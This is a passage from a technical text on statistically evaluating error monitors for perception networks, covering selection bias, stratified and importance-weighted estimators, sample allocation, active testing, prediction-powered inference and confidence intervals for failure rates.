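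Under the heaviest noise, the model-behaviour monitor rejects 46% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones, which is worse than choosing at random. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network and perform worse when a disturbance affects it. Another likely reason is that the network often detects no runway in a noisy image, which leaves the monitor with nothing to check.

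Which monitor is better therefore depends on how often the camera delivers corrupted images. Dario and colleagues do not combine SG and AC into one score, but anyone who has to choose between the monitors must weigh them somehow. Suppose one caught error is worth two false alarms, so the score is SG − 0.5 × AC. A reader can then calculate the score for any mixture of nominal and very bright images from the published figures:

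| Share of very bright images | Input-distribution | Model-behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.034 | 0.007 |
| 1% | −0.030 | 0.008 |
| 14% | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 50% | 0.187 | 0.081 |

When 1% of the images are corrupted, the model-behaviour monitor performs better and the other monitor does more harm than good. The ranking reverses at 50%, so someone who tested on equal numbers of nominal and corrupted images would choose the wrong monitor for an aircraft whose camera rarely fails.

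The 14% crossover depends on the weight given to availability. If one caught error is worth ten false alarms, the input-distribution monitor is better once about 2% of images are very bright. If a caught error is worth only one false alarm, the crossover is about 44%.

The kind of corruption matters just as much. When the strongest fog replaces the brightness change and the weight stays at the original 0.5, the input-distribution monitor never outscores the other monitor. It scores −0.052 on foggy images alone, compared with 0.035 for the other monitor, because it rejects nearly all of these images, including those that the network handles correctly.

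Dario and colleagues defend rejecting so many corrupted images on the grounds that such images are rare. Their rarity does limit the false alarms on them, but if 1% of images are very bright, 97% of the input-distribution monitor's AC comes from nominal images. Rarity also limits the monitor's benefit, since SG rises only from 0.041 to 0.047.

Pooling the nominal images with all 15 corrupted versions would give 35,392 images, 94% of them corrupted. The scores would be 0.121 for the input-distribution monitor and 0.027 for the other monitor. The pooled set would separate the two monitors more clearly than the 2,212 nominal images do, but the resulting ranking would probably be wrong for most aircraft.

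### Why more images need not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average over any sample, random or not. Suppose a fleet of cars records $N$ frames in operation and an engineer labels $n$ of them, a share $f=n/N$. Let $G_j$ be the quantity to average, such as 1 if the model is wrong on frame $j$ and 0 if it is right. Let $u_j$ be 1 if frame $j$ is in the evaluation set and 0 if it is not. Then

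$$\bar G_n-\bar G_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

Here $\bar G_n$ is the average of $G$ over the set, and $\bar G_N$ and $\sigma$ are its average and standard deviation over all $N$ frames. The first factor, $\rho$, is the correlation between $u$ and $G$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is positive if the engineer was more likely to pick frames on which the model is wrong.

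To prove this, we first write the average over the set as the average of $u_jG_j$ over all $N$ frames, divided by $f$. Subtracting $\bar G_N$ leaves the covariance of $u$ and $G$ divided by $f$. That covariance is $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, because $u$ takes only the values 0 and 1. The result holds however the engineer chose the frames. Meng assumes that the recorded values are correct, so the formula covers selection bias and sampling noise together but not label or scoring error.

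Very small correlations do a lot of damage. Suppose the fleet records a million frames and the model is wrong on 0.5% of them, but the engineer's 1,000 labelled frames have an error prevalence of 5%. The error is 0.045, the second factor is 31.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.0705, so

$$\rho=\frac{0.045}{31.6\times0.0705}\approx0.02$$

A correlation of 0.02 inflates the error prevalence tenfold here, though most people would call it negligible. In a simple random sample, the average of $\rho^2$ is $1/(N-1)$, so with a million frames a typical correlation is about 0.001, some twenty times smaller. This holds for every quantity the engineer might want to average.

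Meng also asks how large a simple random sample would have to be to do equally well. The answer is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

and for the 1,000 frames it is about 2.5. This seems absurd until one considers what two random frames would show. They would almost always contain no errors, giving an estimate of 0, which is only 0.005 from the truth.

Suppose the engineer now labels 10,000 frames, chosen in the same way. Errors still make up 5% of the set, so the estimate is still off by 0.045. The formula would give a smaller error if $\rho$ stayed at 0.02, but $\rho$ rises to 0.064, and the effective sample size remains about 2.5. The usual 95% interval narrows from roughly 3.6–6.4% to 4.6–5.4%, and both intervals are far above the true 0.5%. Meng calls this false gain in confidence the Big Data Paradox.

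Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, willingness to report a vote for Donald Trump had a data defect correlation of about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) would have been as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds the same pattern in a poll before the 2024 election. The errors in Trump's share exceeded 10 standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the usual margins in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming.

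An engineer decides how many frames to label, so *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it describes $\rho$ as the only one of the three factors that an analyst can control. But labelling a substantial share of a fleet's frames is rarely affordable, and until $f$ is large, the second factor gives little protection against a biased choice of frames.

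Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the evaluation set, because $u_j$ is 1 for every frame in it. Researchers can calculate it for an election poll only after the votes are counted, and Meng suggests using past values as a guide to the next poll. An engineer could do something similar by comparing an older detector's error rate on its evaluation set with its error rate in service, if someone has labelled a random sample of the service data. The result might not apply to a new detector, because $\rho$ depends on which frames the model gets wrong. For the same reason, a set can be nearly unbiased for false alarms and badly biased for missed pedestrians.

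### The ImageNet replication

Engineers who know that the mix of cases affects the estimates may try to match a new set to an old one on some characteristic. This can go wrong when they measure the characteristic imprecisely, as a well-known attempt shows.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Some researchers suspected that years of comparing models on the original test images had inflated the scores. Models that had done well on the old images lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new ones, and a similar replication of CIFAR-10 produced drops of 3 to 15 points. The models kept almost the same order, however, and each point gained on an old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the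 drops came from the models' trouble with slightly harder images, not from tuning too closely to the old ones.

They had tried to make the new images as hard as the old ones. For each image they measured its selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that the image showed the named category. They then picked new images so that the selection frequencies in each category matched those of the old set. The match looked good, with an average of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new.

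Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the new images were in fact harder than the old ones. Only about ten annotators had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The new images came from a pool of Flickr photographs, many of them poor examples of their category. An image from this pool with a high measured frequency therefore had a fair chance of being a mediocre example that scored well by luck. The old images had already passed a quality filter, so a high frequency among them was more likely to be accurate.

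Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that land heads every time, they match the rigged coins on those ten flips but will land heads only half the time on later flips.

A simple model in the paper puts a number on the effect. It describes the quality of images in the pool by a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that of the old test images by one with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$. If $n$ annotators judge each image, the matched set is a mixture in which only a share

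$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

follows the intended distribution, and the rest follows that of the unfiltered pool. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten annotators, the share is 71%. With forty it is 91%, and it never quite reaches 100%.

To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new, so the new images were 4.5 points behind, where they had previously been two points ahead. Both figures rose, perhaps because the new study screened its annotators and paid them more, but the annotators could not tell which set an image came from. The original data also supported the explanation, because when they repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

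Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how the models would have scored on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. The average drop had been 11.7 ± 1.0 points. Reweighting by the new measurements reduced it to 5.7 points, a standard correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6, and a fuller statistical model reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. The last figure depends on the assumed shapes of the distributions, but even the simplest calculation removes about half the drop. Before the adjustment, each one-point gain on the old images corresponded to a gain of 1.13 points on the new ones. Afterwards it corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points, which weakens one of the original arguments that excessive tuning had not caused the drop. Engstrom and colleagues could not determine how much of the remaining gap came from tuning, from other differences between the images or from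 changes in the annotators' standards.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, later tested five trained people on both sets. On the 590 categories that are objects, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the old images and 11% higher on the new, so the change of images lowered the best model's accuracy more than people's. An evaluation set that is slightly too hard can distort both a system's score and its comparison with the human it would replace.

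Tests of language models show the same kind of noise. To find mathematics problems that a model solves about half the time, *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran the model eight times on each of 10,999 problems and kept the 1,163 with a measured solve rate near one half. Their average solve rate was 0.522 in those eight attempts and 0.552 when measured again with 128. The paper excludes the noisy first measurements from its results. It also warns that raw counts from this set do not give a rate for naturally occurring problems, because the selection deliberately favoured problems on which the model's performance could change.

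An engineer can run into the problem when filling a quota of foggy images. Suppose 1% of recorded frames show fog, and an automatic fog detector classifies 95% of both foggy and clear frames correctly. Of every 10,000 frames, it flags 95 of the 100 foggy ones and 495 of the 9,900 clear ones. Only 16% of the flagged frames show fog, so a quota of 300 filled from them would contain about 48 foggy images. Running the same detector again would flag all 300, but a person looking through them would notice that most are clear.

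## Reweighting a set that was not drawn in proportion

If an evaluation set contains too many foggy images, an engineer who knows the share of fog in operation can correct for this without discarding any. The engineer averages the scores for each condition separately, then weights each average by that condition's share in operation.

Suppose a set of 1,000 labelled images produces these counts:

| | Daylight | Fog |
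|---|---|---|
| Images | 900 | 100 |
| Errors the monitor accepts | 9 | 20 |
| Errors the monitor rejects | 9 | 30 |
| Correct outputs the monitor rejects | 45 | 20 |

Under the simple scoring rule, the raw RH is 29/1,000, or 0.029. But if operation is 98% daylight and 2% fog, the set contains five times too much fog. Let $P_k$ be the share of stratum $k$ in operation, and $\bar h_k$ the average remaining hazard over its images, here the share with an undetected error. The stratified estimator is

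$$\widehat{RH}_{st}=\sum_k P_k\,\bar h_k=0.98\times0.01+0.02\times0.20=0.0138$$

which is less than half the raw figure. The same shares turn a raw SG of 0.039 into 0.0158 and a raw AC of 0.065 into 0.053. SG and RH now add up to 0.0296, the weighted error prevalence, so the old arithmetic check still works as long as both use the same shares.

If $s_k^2$ is the variance of the scores in stratum $k$ and $n_k$ its number of images, the standard error is

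$$SE=\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{P_k^2\,s_k^2}{n_k}}\approx0.00335$$

About 94% of the variance comes from daylight, even though the system does badly in fog. Another 1,000 fog images would reduce the standard error only to about 0.00326.

The standard error does not include uncertainty in the 2% fog share. Each extra percentage point of fog adds 0.0019 to RH, so if the share is between 1% and 5%, RH is between 0.0119 and 0.0195.

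The estimator is valid under two conditions. Every stratum that occurs in operation must have images in the set, because $\bar h_k$ is undefined for a stratum without any. The images in each stratum must also be representative of that stratum in operation, as they are when drawn from it at random.

Wiesbrock recommends reweighting for test results that already exist, such as those from a combinatorial design. The engineer assigns each old test case to a class in the model of the domain, and weights it by the class's modelled probability divided by the class's share of the tests. Labelling the conditions of old tests is usually easier than collecting a new representative set. Wiesbrock warns that reweighting also changes significance levels. In the cat-and-dog example, both testers would report 90.7% after weighting, but with standard errors of about 1.6 and 1.3 percentage points, compared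 with 0.9 for a set of 1,000 photographs in the right proportions.

### Weights for individual images

Strata are a special case of importance sampling, a technique for estimating an average over one distribution from cases drawn from another. If the images come from $q(x)$ instead of $p(x)$, and $h(x)$ is the remaining hazard on image $x$, the estimator is

$$\widehat{RH}_{q}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,h(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

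The reweighted estimate is unbiased because $q$ cancels in the expectation: $\int q\,(p/q)\,h\,dx=\int p\,h\,dx$. This requires $q$ to be positive wherever $p\,h$ is not zero, as Owen (2018) states in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*. Nobody knows in advance where the undetected errors are, so it is safest to make $q$ positive wherever $p$ is.

In the fog example, each daylight image has a weight of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each fog image has a weight of 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. These weights assume that $p$ and $q$ differ only in how often the two conditions occur. An engineer can rarely find more precise weights for photographs, because nobody can calculate the probability of a particular street scene.

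Sometimes the engineer knows the weights only up to a constant factor, for example that fog should count a fifth as much as daylight. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ cancels that factor. The resulting estimate has a small bias that vanishes as the set grows. This method also requires $q$ to be positive wherever $p$ is, even where there are no errors.

### Effective sample size

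Unequal weights usually cost precision. Owen gives a standard measure of the loss, the effective sample size:

$$n_e=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an estimate with the same variance as the weighted one, assuming every score has the same variance and the weights are fixed. It equals $n$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one case has nearly all the weight.

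Suppose an engineer has 990 daylight images and 10 fog images, and wants to use them for a coastal road where fog makes up 20% of driving. Each daylight image gets a weight of 0.81 and each fog image a weight of 20, so $n_e$ is only about 215. One undetected error in fog adds 0.02 to RH, about as much as 25 undetected errors in daylight.

Owen describes a more extreme case, a simulated software project with ten tasks of random length. The aim was to estimate the small probability that the project takes more than 70 days. Stretching every task to four times its usual length made overruns common, but after weighting, the 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them had 43% of the weight. Stretching only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, this estimated the probability at 0.000032 with a standard error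 of about 1%, and reduced the variance by a factor of about 1,200.

The effective sample size in that successful run was only about 7,470 out of 200,000, so the formula can badly understate precision when the scores are related to the weights. It also understates precision in the original fog example, where it gives 934, but a simple random sample would need about 1,210 images to reach the same standard error of 0.00335. This happens because the scores vary most in fog, and the fog images have small weights. A low $n_e$ is therefore a reason to check which cases have the largest weights, but it does not replace the standard error.

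### Oversampling hazards on purpose

The fog example gains precision from having too much fog, so an engineer may want to create such an imbalance deliberately. For a fixed number of labels, the best allocation, named after Neyman, gives each stratum a number of images proportional to its share of operation times the standard deviation of its scores:

$$n_k\propto P_k\,\sigma_k$$

For 1,000 images with the error rates above, this gives 76 fog images for RH, 86 for SG and 36 for AC. A sample in the proportions of operation would have 20. The standard errors show how little the exact number matters near the optimum, and how much it costs to go far beyond it:

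| Daylight / fog images | RH | SG | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 / 20 | 0.00359 | 0.00373 | 0.00705 |
| 900 / 100 | 0.00335 | 0.00338 | 0.00716 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.00438 | 0.00438 | 0.00956 |

With 100 fog images, RH and SG are more precise than in a proportional sample, and AC is slightly less precise because most false alarms occur in daylight. With 500, all three are less precise, although the result for fog alone is more precise.

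Oversampling helps far more when nearly all the danger lies in a rare condition. Owen's slides give a rule of thumb that estimating a probability $\varepsilon$ with a relative standard error of 10% takes about $100/\varepsilon$ random cases. In the earlier example, low sun on a wet road made up 0.2% of driving and added 0.0006 to the failure rate. If the monitor catches none of these failures, estimating their contribution to RH that precisely would take about 167,000 random images. With 1,000 random images, only two on average would show the condition, and the standard error of the contribution would be 0.00077, which is larger than the contribution. With 500 images drawn from the condition, the standard error would be 0.00004.

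The other 500 labels then have to cover 99.8% of driving. The standard error of AC rises by about 41%, because half as many ordinary images are available to measure false alarms. The estimate of RH could also miss undetected errors in ordinary driving. If the rate of such errors were 0.5%, there would be an 8% chance of seeing none in 500 images, but they would add eight times as much to RH as the rare condition does.

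In theory, the best sampling density for estimating any average is proportional to $p(x)\,|h(x)|$. For RH under the simple scoring rule, this means drawing only undetected errors, which is impossible without already knowing where they are. For AC it means drawing only false alarms. No image is both, so a set that was ideal for RH would contain no information about AC, and a single set used to estimate both has to be a compromise.

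Owen recommends a defensive mixture as protection against a poor choice of $q$. The engineer draws a share $\alpha$ of the images from ordinary operation and the rest from the hazards, and weights every image by $p(x)$ divided by the density of the mixture. No weight can then exceed $1/\alpha$, however badly the engineer has guessed where the hazards are. If half the images come from ordinary operation, no image has a weight above 2.

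### Choosing which operational images to label

A fleet can record millions of images, but people can label only a few of them. If an engineer uses a random procedure to choose which images to label, the selection probabilities are known exactly, and so are the weights. The weights correct for the engineer's choices, but not for how the fleet collected the images.

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) applied this kind of operational testing to neural networks. Its method selects images so that the network's internal features have nearly the same distribution in the sample as in the whole log. In its experiments, this method needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling to reach the same precision. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST, which instead favors images that the network probably gets wrong and corrects for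 this in the estimate. Developers can use the errors it finds to improve the network.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight methods on eleven networks, nine that classify images and two that predict steering angles. With 200 labels, most of the methods estimated accuracy about equally well. The method from 2019 was among the least accurate on one of the image collections, so it did not halve the number of labels needed there. The methods differed more in how many errors they found. On handwritten digits, simple random sampling found about 15 errors among the 200 images, while DeepEST, which is guided by the network's confidence, found about 80. However, DeepEST was also one of the two methods with the worst accuracy estimates.

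The other was a two-stage method whose estimates were occasionally far off. Guerriero and colleagues trace these estimates to errors that the network made with high confidence. A simpler scheme shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance of selecting an image is proportional to one minus the network's confidence, and that this difference averages 0.1 over the log. An image with a confidence of 0.999 then has a weight of 0.1/0.001, or 100. If it is among 200 selected images and the network is wrong on it, it alone adds 100/200, or 0.5, to the estimated error rate.

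Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on 17 models that classify computer code. They tested thirteen methods, twelve of which used one of seven risk scores, such as the model's confidence or how unusual an input's internal features are. The typical errors in estimated accuracy with 200 labels were:

| Method | Duplicate code | Technical debt | Security flaws |
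|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Strata spread over the risk score | 0.019–0.023 | 0.021–0.030 | 0.028–0.033 |
| One risky case from each random group | 0.085–0.113 | 0.061–0.132 | 0.125–0.167 |

The ranges cover the seven risk scores. The method in the second row divides the log into strata by risk, samples at random within each stratum and combines the results with the stratified estimator. Its advantage for security flaws is equivalent to 6% to 32% of the labels, depending on the score, and an engineer would not know beforehand which score was best. The method in the last row divides the log into 200 random groups and picks one case from each, favouring risky ones. It did about as well as simple random sampling in most of the 2024 image tests, but on code its error was two to five times as large.

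The best method for estimating accuracy found no more errors than random sampling did. For duplicate code, both found about 40 errors in 200 cases, while the method in the last row found between 71 and 97.

### Active testing

Active testing uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the tested model will go wrong. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced the approach along with a way to remove the bias it creates. *ProEval* (2026) gives the formula. Let $N$ be the number of cases in the pool, $M$ the number of labels and $r_m$ the number of cases still unlabelled just before the $m$-th selection. If the case selected at that step had probability $q_m$, its score receives the weight

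$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{r_m-1}\left(\frac{1}{r_m\,q_m}-1\right)$$

and the estimate is the average of the $M$ weighted scores. If every remaining case is equally likely at each step, the bracket is zero and all weights are 1. The weights also move towards 1 as $M$ approaches $N$, because there is less and less left out to correct for.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation the method requires by using a surrogate that is smaller than the tested model and needs no updating between labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a version adapted to longer answers did no better than random sampling. When the surrogate was confident about a question that was hard for the tested model, the question was unlikely to be selected, but received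 a very large weight if it was.

Liu and colleagues use five strata instead of individual weights. Their surrogate answers every question ten times, and they group the questions by how much the answers differ in meaning. They then allocate labels by an approximation to Neyman's rule and use the stratified estimator. On four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision, for example 144 instead of 200.

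On one benchmark they also compared allocation rules. The mean squared error was 91% of random sampling's when labels were allocated in proportion to stratum size, 84% with the approximate Neyman rule and 83% with the true one, which requires knowing all the answers. At one budget the approximation had a lower error than the true rule, 81% compared with 86%. The true rule should be the best possible for those strata, apart from rounding, so differences of a few points between methods may be noise.

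### Combining labels with automatic predictions

Prediction-powered inference also uses the images that nobody labels. An automatic checker predicts the score of every image, and a small labelled sample shows how far the predictions are off. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimator as

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U}g_j+\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big(Z_j-\lambda g_j\big)$$

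where $L$ images have true scores $Z_j$, another $U$ have only predictions $g_j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much to rely on the checker. For any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is unbiased even if the checker is not, because the checker's average error cancels between the two sums. This requires the labelled images to come from the same distribution as the others.

Suppose a slower, larger detector acts as the checker, and flags an undetected error wherever it disagrees with an output that the monitor accepted. People find undetected errors in 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen images. The checker flags 40 of the 1,000, including 25 of those 30. It also flags 3.8% of another 100,000 images. With $\lambda=1$, the estimated RH is 0.038 + (0.030 − 0.040) = 0.028, which is about as precise as an estimate from 1,440 labels alone. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.61, which gives an estimated RH of 0.029, about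 as precise as an estimate from 2,000 labels alone.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which introduces a software library for these methods, reports its gains as the same ratio of effective to actual labels. It also covers variants that choose $\lambda$ separately in each stratum or label uncertain cases more often. For a set with too much fog, an engineer could use the stratified variant to correct the checker separately in daylight and fog, then weight the results by the operational shares. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of labels, which reduce to the classical ones if the predictions are uninformative.

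The gain depends on the checker's accuracy. In simulations with 200 labels and the predictions used at full strength, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that a perfect prediction rule shortened the 95% interval from 1.15 to 0.45, a partly correct one shortened it to 0.74, and a poor one lengthened it to 1.22. Choosing the best $\lambda$ prevents this lengthening in large samples, but *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes that this is not guaranteed in small ones. It also found only a marginal gain when a language model's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

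Training the checker on the same labels later used to correct it is a worse mistake. In the simulations, doing this meant that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. Training the checker on one part of the labels and correcting it with another part raised this to 94.0%.

### Reliability from an operational profile

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use very small strata, which they call cells. Reliability engineers call the input distribution an operational profile. If $\text{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell, the overall probability of misclassification is

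$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

This method also uses the stratified estimator, but obtains both factors differently. It estimates $\text{Op}_i$ by smoothing the collected data into a density, and $\lambda_i$ by generating random inputs within the cell and running the model on them. The cells are smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, so the method assumes that each cell has a single correct label. A few labelled points can therefore supply the correct labels for many generated inputs.

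In their main illustration, each input is a point in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The model's average error over all cells is 0.0030. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raises this to 0.0049, because the errors cluster near the middle of the square, where inputs are common.

On ordinary test data, however, the same model was wrong 1.8% of the time, almost four times as often. If the test data come from the operational profile, that figure directly estimates the same probability. Part of the gap probably comes from how Dong and colleagues treat cells that contain no data. They give each empty cell the label that the model predicts most often in it, so if the model is consistently wrong throughout the cell, its estimated error there is zero.

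The upper confidence bound is also doubtful. The published value of 0.004899 follows only if the 0.000004 listed as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

The method relies on seven assumptions, including that the data represent the operational profile, that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the first of these may not hold in practice, because developers often collect balanced training data.

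Images also have too many dimensions to divide into cells this way. With 250 divisions per dimension, two dimensions give 62,500 cells and three give 15.6 million. The underwater robot in one of the case studies takes images of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, which have 196,608 dimensions. Any dataset would leave almost all of the cells empty, and no computer could visit them all.

They solve this by compressing each image to eight numbers with a neural network and estimating the density in that smaller space. They then turn the compressed points back into images, test the model on small variations of a random selection of them, and average the results with the densities as weights. The estimate depends on whether the compression preserves what matters for safety. In the robot example, the compression keeps the main objects but blurs the background.

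The weighting may also count frequency twice. Common kinds of image already appear more often in the collected data, so if every image has an equal chance of selection, weighting by density gives the common ones extra weight a second time. If two cells of equal size hold 98% and 2% of operation, the rarer one would get 0.04% of the weight. Dong and colleagues report that, on handwritten digits, very uneven weights made the variance oscillate and the upper bound loose, as one would expect when a few cases carry most of the weight.

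### Wrong shares, absent strata and unrecorded conditions

Reducing random error in the shares often takes little work. To estimate the share of fog, someone only has to check whether each image shows fog, without labelling every pedestrian. If the 2% comes from 1,000 random frames checked this way, its standard error is 0.44 percentage points, which raises the standard error of RH only from 0.00335 to about 0.00345. But if the frames all come from summer and the car will also drive in winter, checking more summer frames will not correct the share.

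Reweighting cannot correct for a stratum with no images. If snow accounts for 1% of operation and the set contains no snow images, the estimator has no value to multiply by 0.01. Rescaling the other shares to add up to 1 hides the gap, because it gives snow the average result for daylight and fog. An engineer can still bound the missing stratum's contribution.

Weights also cannot correct for a condition that nobody recorded. Suppose all 100 fog images show light fog, but half of foggy driving takes place in dense fog, where undetected errors occur on 60% of images. The true rate in fog is then 40%, and RH is 0.0178 instead of 0.0138, but nobody could detect this from the counts for daylight and fog.

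Reweighting can make an estimate worse. It corrects the proportions of the strata but not the choice of images within them, and the two biases may have offset each other. Suppose the engineer chose easy daylight scenes and hard foggy ones, so that the true rates of undetected errors are 2.5% in daylight and 10% in fog, rather than the 1% and 20% measured on the set. The true RH is then 0.0265. The raw estimate of 0.029 is too high by 0.0025, while the weighted estimate of 0.0138 is too low by 0.0127.

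## Sample size and margins of error

A second set of 1,000 images, collected in the same way as the first, would give slightly different estimates. A margin of error describes how large such differences are likely to be. It covers only sampling noise, not selection bias, label error or scoring error.

### Intervals for SG, RH and AC

Under the simple scoring rule, each measure is a count divided by the number of images. In the thousand-image example, the monitor rejected 30 errors (SG), accepted 20 errors (RH) and rejected 95 correct outputs (AC). If the images are independent draws from operation, each count follows a binomial distribution. For a count of $k$ among $n$ images, the exact 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

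$$\Pr(X\ge k\mid n,p_L)=0.025\qquad \Pr(X\le k\mid n,p_U)=0.025$$

A count of $k$ or more would occur less than 2.5% of the time if the true rate were below $p_L$, as would a count of $k$ or fewer if the true rate were above $p_U$. The range from $p_L$ to $p_U$ is the Clopper–Pearson interval.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SG | 0.030 | 0.020 to 0.043 |
| RH | 0.020 | 0.012 to 0.031 |
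| AC | 0.095 | 0.078 to 0.115 |

The rarer the event, the wider the interval is relative to the estimate. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that decides 50,000 times whether to let a car carry out its planned manoeuvre, and makes two misses. The estimated miss rate is 0.00004, but the exact interval runs from about 0.000005 to 0.00014, so its upper end is about 30 times its lower end.

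The binomial interval does not apply when scores can take other values, such as the drone's landing-site score, or when a needless stop can itself cause a crash. The engineer can then calculate the difference $d_i$ that the monitor makes on each image and use

$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of these differences and $s$ is their standard deviation. This also requires independent images, and enough of them that a handful do not determine the result. For a reweighted set, the stratified standard error takes the place of $s/\sqrt n$.

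### Comparing two monitors on the same images

Suppose monitor A catches 30 of the 50 errors in the set and monitor B catches 40. Their SGs are 0.030 and 0.040. If we treat these as results from two separate sets, the difference is 0.010 ± 0.016, which doesn't show which monitor is better.

But both monitors saw the same images, so most of the luck in drawing the set affected them equally. Suppose B caught 29 of the 30 errors that A caught, plus 11 that A missed. The monitors then differ on only 12 errors. Scoring each image as +1 if only B caught the error, −1 if only A did and 0 otherwise gives a mean difference of 0.010 ± 0.007, so B is probably better. An exact test also supports this. If the monitors were equally good, each of the 12 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur only 0.6% of the time.

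The paired calculation requires the images to be independent, but the monitors' decisions can depend on each other to any degree. It also requires a record of each decision, which a table of averages does not contain. In the runway experiment, two monitors had SGs of 0.041 and 0.040, or about 91 and 88 of the 2,212 images. The margin on the difference is about ±0.002 if the second monitor caught only errors that the first also caught, and about ±0.012 if they caught entirely different errors. The published figures do not show which margin is closer to the truth.

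### When no failures appear

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each case and the cases are independent, it passes $n$ cases without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A monitor that lets no errors through on 1,000 images could therefore still have an RH of 0.003. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs 29,956 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,400. (The 3/n bound puts the whole 5% on one side. The two-sided interval above gives about 3.7/n.)

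The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. The guarantee weakens if developers keep submitting new versions. If they submit three for separate tests, and each has a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one passes is 14%.

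### Choosing the number of cases in advance

Wiesbrock gives a formula for estimating a small failure rate to within a chosen margin $d$:

$$n\ge\left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2p$$

Here $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula comes from the usual margin of error, $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, with $1-p$ rounded to 1. If the engineer expects a failure rate of 0.001 and wants to estimate it to within 0.0005, they need about 15,400 cases, which would contain about 15 failures.

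The cases must be independent random draws from operation or from a model of it. The engineer has to guess $p$ before testing. If the true rate is 0.002, the margin grows to about 0.0007. If no failures occur, the estimated margin is zero, which is clearly wrong, so the engineer should use the zero-failure bound instead.

A second formula from Wiesbrock applies when the test has to end in a decision. Let $p_0$ be the highest acceptable failure rate, and suppose the developers believe that the true rate $p$ is half of it. Let $\alpha$ be the accepted chance of rejecting a system that is as good as they believe, and $\beta$ the accepted chance of passing one that fails at the rate $p_0$. Write $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ for the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with those probabilities, and $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $\sigma_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ for the standard deviations of a single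 test result at the two failure rates. Then

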